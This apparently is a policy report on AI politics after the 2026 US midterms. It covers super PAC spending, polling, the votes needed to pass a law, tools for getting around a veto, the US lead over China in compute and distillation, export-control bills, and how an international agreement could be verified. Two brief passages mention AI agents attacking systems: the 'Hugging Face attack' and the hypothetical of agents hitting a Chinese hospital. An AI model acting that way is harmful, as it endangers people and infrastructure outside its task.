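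When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will be able to investigate AI companies and block bills they dislike. Passing a law that slows AI will be much harder, because President Trump can veto it.

### How much AI affected the result

The cost of living mattered more to voters than AI did. Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026) lists a poll from August 28–31 in which 47% of registered voters said the cost of living would be the single most important factor in their vote. The war with Iran and worries about corruption also hurt Republicans, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

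Data centers were also an issue, though a smaller one. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But a voter can call several issues crucial, so these answers don't show that data centers changed many votes.

The Ohio Senate race is one of the contests most likely to have been decided by data centers. Sherrod Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, who had voted for tax breaks for data center developers. Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that the issue was an "anchor" around Husted's neck. Democrats who took hard lines on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher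 regulations ahead* (2026).

However, Democrats gained nine Senate seats and 46 House seats nationwide, so these candidates might have won anyway. In Texas, Governor Abbott lost despite his late switch to pausing data centers. Local ballots give clearer evidence of what voters thought, and 43 cities voted to restrict data center development.

### What the AI industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its donors include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Public First, also called Public First Action, wants stricter rules and gets money from Anthropic and Dario Amodei.

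Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress had won, with two races undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These results are weak evidence of which side persuaded more voters, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

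The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million opposing him. But the race hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman canceled a planned $25 million donation, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

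Both networks then mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed campaign finance records and found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The biggest exception was in South Carolina, where a group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

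Public First's most useful wins may be the elections of Scott Wiener, who wrote the California AI law SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. Both state legislators will enter the House in January.

Campaign spending doesn't guarantee a politician's support either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

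### What voters want

Reuters and Ipsos asked about AI in two polls shortly before the election. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers the first, and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers the second. The table also includes polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), AP-NORC and Pew Research Center (*Topline questionnaire*, 2026), and a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. Words in quotation marks are the pollster's own, and the other questions are paraphrased.

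| Poll | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 17–20 | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Same poll | Same | Which matters more, developing AI safely or staying ahead of the world? | 73% safely, 23% staying ahead |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 30–October 5 | 3,526 registered voters | Do you support stricter regulation of AI? | Yes: 80% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans |
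| Same poll | Same | Do you support limits on building data centers? | Yes: 56% overall, 43% of Republicans |
| AP-NORC, September | Americans | How fast is AI developing? | 64% "too fast" |
| Pew, June 22–28 | Adults | How important is US leadership in AI? | 43% extremely or very important |
| Fox News, May | Registered voters | How urgent is federal action on AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |
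| Quinnipiac, March | Adults | Is the government "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not"? | 13% yes, 74% no |

Support for regulation is broad and includes most Republicans. It is weaker evidence of support for slowing down, because people can want audits and incident reports without wanting new models to be delayed. When Reuters and Ipsos asked directly about slowing down, a majority approved, but about a third of respondents were unsure or didn't answer. They also asked days after the leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown, and didn't mention any downsides. Support might fall if a slowdown meant a weaker stock market or a longer wait for a drug.

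Voters call AI regulation urgent when a pollster asks about it alone, but they choose the cost of living when they have to name a single top issue. A senator could therefore vote against an AI bill and keep the votes of most people who support the bill, as long as they agree with her about prices.

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s shows that even strong public support can achieve little in Congress. Polls at the time found that about 70% of Americans wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected the idea and President Reagan opposed it. Irreplaceable, a new advocacy group, has modeled a campaign to halt all frontier AI development on the freeze movement, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

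### The stock market fall

On November 5, two days after the vote, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. NDTV attributes the fall to fear that Democrats would restrict data centers and slow AI development. Nvidia fell 9.3% and the chipmaker AMD fell 17.3%. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 9.8%, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell 7.5%.

The pattern fits a fear that companies will build fewer data centers, since all four firms profit from their construction. But Mesa (2026), *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, had reported in Newsweek by Wednesday morning that Democrats had won both chambers, so if the election alone had caused the drop, most of it should have come that day. AMD's shares also fell nearly twice as much as Nvidia's, which suggests that investors had other worries about AMD.

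Share prices reflect expected profits rather than the pace of research, so the fall would not show that research will slow, even if the election caused all of it. Charging data centers more for electricity, for example, could reduce profits without delaying any models. Anthropic's share price rose when the company delayed its next model.

### How many votes a law needs

A bill needs a majority in both chambers, and usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override him with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Assuming everyone votes, the numbers are:

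| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Passing a bill would be easier in the House than in the Senate. Even if all 41 winners supported by Leading the Future were House Democrats who voted no, 219 Democrats would be left, one more than necessary. In the Senate, every Democratic no vote has to be offset by another Republican yes vote.

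Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but this wouldn't help much while Trump can veto the bills they pass. Republicans rarely vote to override him, and Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in his first term. That was his veto of the annual defense bill, which he rejected partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. The House voted 322 to 87 to override, and the Senate voted 81 to 13.

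Ritesh Malik, an entrepreneur quoted by NDTV, expects no sweeping AI law before 2029, when Trump leaves office. That seems likely unless there is a disaster or Trump changes his mind. Trump is open to some restrictions. His administration took Claude Fable 5 offline, and the accord he signed says that legislation may eventually make sense.

### What Congress plans to do in 2027

Bills that haven't become law expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats also have other priorities for their first 100 days, including reversing cuts to Medicaid and restoring health insurance tax credits. Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably become speaker, emphasized affordability, healthcare and immigration in an interview reported by CBS News in *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*.

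Several AI proposals could return in 2027, and most of them wouldn't change the pace of development much.

| Proposal | Likely effect on the pace of frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence | Would stop development at some level of capability, depending on how the law defines superintelligence |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data center moratorium | Would slow growth in computing power |
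| Federal safety standards and continuous outside evaluation | Could slow development if a company has to stop when its model fails |
| Trahan's frontier safety bill, with disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement | Small, but would give later limits better evidence |
| Incident reports and transparency rules | Small |
| A required "kill switch" for stopping AI systems after a breach | Small unless someone uses it |
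| Representative Celeste Maloy's bill to evaluate AI for nuclear risks | Small |

The third row matters most because it could attract members who would never vote for a ban. A law that made passing the evaluation a condition of further training would be close to what Amodei wants.

Plans for hearings are less specific. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, says tech executives will need "to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". Senators are also considering creating a new committee to handle AI regulation.

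### Disagreement inside both parties

Democrats agree that AI needs more rules but disagree on how far those rules should go. Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, wants to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported with nearly $600,000, wants federal legislation to preserve American innovation and competitiveness. The new members won't settle this, because they include both moderates and at least five candidates supported by the Democratic Socialists of America. Democrats also disagree about how much a federal law should override state laws.

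Most Republican voters want stricter AI regulation, while Trump wants faster development. Josh Hawley is already investigating OpenAI, and some other Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development. It therefore looks possible to find four Republican senators who would support a moderate bill, but very difficult to find 11 who would vote to override a Trump veto.

Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that Democrats match their proposals to the framework the White House published in March. In that framework, the White House asks Congress to protect children, limit increases in electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. Trump might well sign a bill like that, but it would do almost nothing to slow frontier development.

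Nat Purser is more hopeful about regulation. She works for an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, and she sees "real dealmaking potential" because the public is paying attention and states keep passing laws. An obvious deal would trade mandatory audits for some limits on state laws. This deal could improve safety, but companies that passed the audits could develop AI as fast as before.

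### Ways around a veto

Congress can attach AI rules to a bill that the president doesn't want to veto. It passes a defense policy bill every year, and it has to pass spending bills to keep the government open. A defense bill could require companies that sell AI to the Pentagon to give outside evaluators access, or to wait before using a new model to build the next one. A company could refuse the contract, but it would lose an important customer. These bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and supporters of overriding state AI laws have already failed to get their own proposal into one of them.

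Spending bills can also block specific agency actions. Since 2014, they have barred the Justice Department from using its money to interfere with state medical marijuana programs. Congress could similarly bar the department from funding its task force for challenging state AI laws. This wouldn't slow AI development by itself, since current state laws barely affect it, but it would help protect a stricter law if a state passed one.

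The Senate also has to confirm many of the president's appointees, which takes a simple majority. A Democratic majority could, for example, refuse to confirm a new commerce secretary until the administration agreed to publish its tests of frontier models.

Subpoenas are Congress's quickest tool, because they need neither 60 votes nor the president's signature. A committee could demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, or OpenAI's internal messages about the Hugging Face attack. Courts require a subpoena to serve a legitimate legislative purpose, which is easy to show while Congress is writing AI bills. If a company refuses, Trump's Justice Department could decline to prosecute it, but Congress can also sue to enforce the subpoena.

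Hearings could also delay the release of a dangerous model, because an executive has good reason not to launch it shortly before testifying about it.

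## Whether China would overtake a slower United States

A law that slowed American AI companies wouldn't bind their Chinese rivals. In September President Trump called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The objection is serious because China's best models are only months behind America's. But Chinese labs have stayed that close partly by following American work, so slowing American development would probably slow them too.

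### How far behind China is

Researchers usually measure how far Chinese models trail American ones by finding when an American model first scored as well on tests as a given Chinese model. Epoch AI puts the average gap at about seven months. It also put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

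In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a somewhat smaller gap, with leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about equal to closed models released four to seven months earlier. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the lead.

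The gap also changes abruptly because each lab releases a new model only every few weeks or months. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead a popular coding leaderboard. By November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

All these measures are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time a Chinese lab would need to reach today's best American score. That gap matters more for whether China could overtake the United States, but it can only be forecast.

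### How ChinaTalk and Forethought reached their figures

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if its labs couldn't follow American work. The estimate relies on calculations by IFP, which found that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch measures, which mildly supports the estimate, though IFP had little evidence on how much distillation helps.

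Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute adds about 3.25 months to the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* used a higher figure, treating a tenfold advantage as a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. If that is right, America's lead is larger, but giving up compute would also shorten it by more.

Parrack (2026), writing for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is in compute rather than in a research lead of a few months. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. He also estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a similar Chinese lab, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. These figures imply that research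 speed grows roughly with the square root of compute.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute depends on when and how one counts, but it depends much more on whether one compares countries or labs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of compute and China 12%, a national ratio of 6.4 to one. The table converts each ratio into months of lead at IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling.

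| Comparison | US advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead if the US side loses half its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top labs (IFP) | 16 to 1 | 13.0 months | 9.8 months |
| Countries (Parrack) | 9 to 1 | 10.3 months | 7.1 months |
| Countries (RAND) | 6.4 to 1 | 8.7 months | 5.5 months |
| One lab against another (Parrack) | 3.5 to 1 | 5.9 months | 2.6 months |

The last row is the most worrying for supporters of a slowdown, because labs, rather than countries, build models. That row is hard to reconcile with IFP's ratio for the top labs, though the two may cover different companies.

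### What China gets from American progress

ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Distillation is the best-documented way the labs save effort by following. Helen Toner (2026), of Georgetown University, told the Senate that Anthropic had linked three Chinese companies to more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges with its models. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an *Economist* article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that by September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages collected by five Chinese companies in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, mostly about software engineering and other long tasks.

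CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that companies also commonly use distillation with permission, often to make smaller versions of their own models. It is especially useful to Chinese labs now because American companies spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods. A Chinese lab can skip much of that trial and error by training on the finished model's answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

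Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks people exaggerate the effect of distillation. He agrees that it gives a model a good start at reasoning but doesn't think it drives most Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that distillation mainly helps independent labs that lack data, and that China's big technology companies need it much less. The size of Alibaba's alleged campaign makes the claim about big companies harder to believe. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

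New defenses against distillation provide a better test. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillers, and Anthropic says early evidence shows these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Z.AI then missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One late model is weak evidence, and the defenses may not last. Resellers offer Claude through foreign proxies, and distillers can still collect the code a model writes when its reasoning is hidden.

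Chinese labs also learn from published methods, and they can buy datasets and training environments at much lower prices a few months after American labs buy them. They would keep some of these benefits no matter how well Anthropic protected Claude. American labs, in turn, can use the efficiency methods that DeepSeek publishes.

Theft could erase the lead much faster, because China would have a model the same day its spies copied the weights. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND report in arguing that American labs aren't on track to protect their weights from a hostile government. A slowdown that gave the labs time to improve security might therefore preserve more of the lead than it took away.

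Finally, Chinese companies use American chips. Andrew Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that they had smuggled billions of dollars' worth. They also rent chips in foreign data centers, a practice that a Commerce Department rule has restricted since November 19. Some operators that already rent out large amounts of computing need permission to continue after February 17, 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

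### If American labs lost half their research compute

At IFP's rate, halving American compute would shorten the American lead from compute by about 3.25 months. The actual gap might shrink by less, because a Chinese lab has less to copy when the leader is closer. If distillation kept recovering half of the lead from compute, the gap would fall from 6.5 months to 4.9. If it always recovered 6.5 months, the gap would fall to about 3.3.

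By Parrack's figures, a lab that lost half its compute would work at about 70% of its old speed and lose roughly 3.5 months of progress a year, if research speed grows with the square root of compute. At that rate, a seven-month lead would last two years if China's labs kept their current pace, and longer if they had fewer new American models to learn from.

However, some proposals would cut research much more. The AI Futures Project's August minimums would cut its example lab's capabilities research 13-fold. If each halving of research shortens the lead by 3.25 months, that would remove about 12 months of the 13-month lead. The group's later 15% cap would remove about seven. ChinaTalk's conclusion that the lead would probably survive is reassuring about a moderate slowdown, but it doesn't show that the United States could safely adopt the strictest limits alone.

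A complete halt would be riskier still. If a Chinese lab's own research is about half as fast as an American lab's, it would need roughly 13 months to make up seven months of American progress, or less if it could distill the American models. So China could catch up within about a year of an American halt, and after that its labs would be at the frontier.

### If American labs held back finished models for six months

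A delay in releases, by contrast, lengthens the American lead. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January 2027 and would normally release it in March. A Chinese lab that trails American releases by seven months would match it in October. If the American lab had to wait another six months, until September, a Chinese lab that relied on copying the released model would catch up in April 2028. A Chinese lab that worked alone might catch up in February 2028, 13 months after the American lab finished the model. China would therefore reach that level of capability four to six months later than it otherwise would have.

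Customers wouldn't see this larger lead, because they could compare only released models. The Chinese model would still arrive five to seven months after the American one. American companies would meanwhile be selling older models, and some customers might switch to cheap Chinese ones. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) raised this worry after the government took Claude Fable 5 offline.

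Delaying a model's public release would protect the public from some misuse and keep China from legally copying the model in the meantime, but it wouldn't slow frontier development unless the government also restricted labs' internal use. A longer delay would also give spies more time to steal the model before its release.

### How the United States could lose its lead

Smuggling matters a lot to individual Chinese companies but has less effect on the overall gap between China and the United States. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. If smugglers brought in $10 billion worth of chips a year, that would be more than half of Alibaba's average annual investment but only 1.5% of the four American companies'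 planned spending.

Weaker export controls could have a much larger effect. In January 2026 the Trump administration began considering license applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which officials had previously expected to refuse. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for the year (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). A training run of 10²⁷ operations, about the size of today's frontier runs, would take around 320,000 of these chips three months at typical efficiency, so two million could do six such runs at once.

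The Chinese government has reportedly said it will approve H200 purchases only in exceptional cases, so China may receive far fewer than that. But doubling China's compute would shrink the US lead as much as halving US compute would. If the United States slowed its labs and loosened its export controls at the same time, both policies would reduce its lead.

China could also pool its compute in one national project. Suppose China has one unit of compute and five American companies share nine units equally, so each has 1.8. If each lost half, it would have 0.9, slightly less than the Chinese project. This possibility is the best reason to distrust the nine-to-one ratio. But the Chinese government would have to take chips away from companies that are serving customers, and chips of different makes in scattered data centers are hard to use for one training run. The US government might also notice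 in time to let American labs resume or work together.

A breakthrough that needs little compute is harder to plan for. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying American methods or distilling American models mainly helps a lab catch up. To take the lead, a lab with less compute would have to improve its algorithms and data faster than its rivals. This is possible, but labs with more chips can run more experiments, and they can adopt a rival's discovery once they learn of it.

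A secret discovery would be more dangerous. Most leading Chinese labs now publish their models' weights, so Americans can study them. The Blaze's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) reports that Beijing is preparing to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it does, the United States could lose its lead without noticing. Even now, estimates of the gap differ by several months, so a measured lead of two months could be no lead at all. A government that slowed its companies would need a larger lead than that and better intelligence about unreleased Chinese models.

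Chinese chipmaking is less likely to close the gap soon. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that Chinese chips will remain behind the frontier and expensive to make in 2027 and 2028. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's chips can support long training runs. If they can, the estimates above would need revising.

### Is any lead too valuable to spend?

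80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. If he is right, even a small chance of falling behind could be worse than all the harms a slowdown might prevent.

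A lead measured in months may also become more valuable as AI progress speeds up. If the pace doubles, a seven-month lead represents as much progress as a 14-month lead did before. On this view, the United States should be least willing to slow down when AI starts to automate research, which is when most advocates of pacing want to slow down most.

But Aschenbrenner also says that every month of lead matters for safety, because two countries in a close race would abandon caution. If a lead is valuable because it gives the leader time to be careful, the leader has to use some of that time eventually.

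Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and wants to make the lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation. One solution would be for the government to set a threshold in advance, allowing limits on American labs while the estimated gap stayed above, say, five months, and relaxing them if it fell below that. The estimates are imprecise, but they would give supporters and opponents of limits something specific to debate.

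### The export-control bills

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that in September Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers. Three bills would do much of what he wants.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips more powerful than the H200, and give Congress 30 days to block other licenses for advanced AI chips | Advanced by a House committee in January 2026 |
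| MATCH Act | Write controls on chipmaking equipment into law and press allies to adopt them | Passed by a House committee by June 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control access to advanced chips through cloud services | Passed by the House; before the Senate in July 2026 |

The MATCH Act would take the longest to have an effect, because machines sold today will make chips for years, but it would close the largest gap in the equipment rules. American companies can't service the machines in China's most advanced chip factories, but ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar restrictions. After that, the United States would extend its rules to foreign products that contain American technology, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill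 Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains.

The main complaint about the Remote Access Security Act is that it could cover ordinary cloud customers in friendly countries. The Blaze's commentary proposes that officials distinguish a Canadian researcher from a Chinese military lab, and routine use of a model from a huge training run. The Commerce Department's November rule already addresses part of the problem, though a future administration could repeal it more easily than a law.

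Senate Democrats were pressing Trump on export controls before he met Xi Jinping in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Support for tighter controls grew in November after a scandal over Nvidia and the company Megaspeed. Many Republicans then signaled support for a bill on chip exports, as Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of protecting loopholes for China to exploit. If export-control bills don't pass this year, the next Congress may be more willing to pass them.

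Critics question whether controls can decide the competition. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the controls partly to the belief that whoever builds human-level AI first wins everything. Controls give Chinese developers a strong reason to switch to Chinese chips, as DeepSeek is trying to do with Huawei's. They could therefore widen the American lead for a few years but make it harder to maintain later. That might be a reasonable trade if the next few years are the dangerous ones and the United States uses them to make AI safer.

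### Beijing's response and the September talks

Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips and to agree with China on limits, and Beijing has responded mainly to the restrictions. The foreign ministry called his position "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* described his essay as a "Cold War playbook". China's commerce ministry also rejected American accusations about distillation as groundless. It said many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai argued that American officials had politicized a neutral technical practice.

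China may still be willing to negotiate. Its foreign ministry said that all parties should work together on AI, and Xi has called for a global framework for governing it. Anthropic argues that China is more likely to agree to safety talks if the United States has a clear lead. But Beijing would obviously want looser export controls in return for an agreement, and loosening them would reduce the lead that lets the United States slow down safely if the agreement fails.

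The day after Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned another exchange by November. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the incident channel and the encouragement of further cooperation.

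The channel could be useful quickly. If agents like OpenAI's attacked a Chinese hospital, officials in Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an act of war. Limits on development would probably take much longer. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but did not sign their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles until 1972.

### Could anyone verify an agreement?

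A ban on very large training runs would be the easiest agreement to check. The 320,000 chips needed for a three-month frontier run would draw about 450 megawatts, and satellite images would show the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors could also track new chips, because only a few factories make them. MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations would be far harder to enforce, because a run of that size needs only about 320 chips for three months, and a government could hide them in an ordinary office building.

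Inspectors would also have to determine what known data centers were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to see whether the results matched the saved copies. This would catch many lies, but both countries would have to trust the chips and the software on them.

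Reinforcement learning makes the inspectors' job harder. During much of this training, a model generates answers, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. To tell training from serving customers, inspectors might have to read samples of the answers, and those samples could contain private conversations or military secrets. A lab could also divide the training among several sites.

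Amodei acknowledges that checking whether authoritarian governments comply would be difficult. Even Anthropic, which invited METR's evaluators in, hides some things from them. Chinese officials would hardly give American inspectors more access than Anthropic gave METR, and Americans would worry that Chinese inspectors were spies. The two governments might accept automated checks that revealed only whether a data center had broken the rules, but someone would first have to build them and show that neither side could tamper with them.

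An agreement wouldn't need to detect every violation immediately. If inspectors discovered a secret three-month training run just as it ended, a country with a seven-month lead would still have time to restart its own research. A country with a one-month lead might not, so it would have to demand much stricter inspections or refuse to sign.
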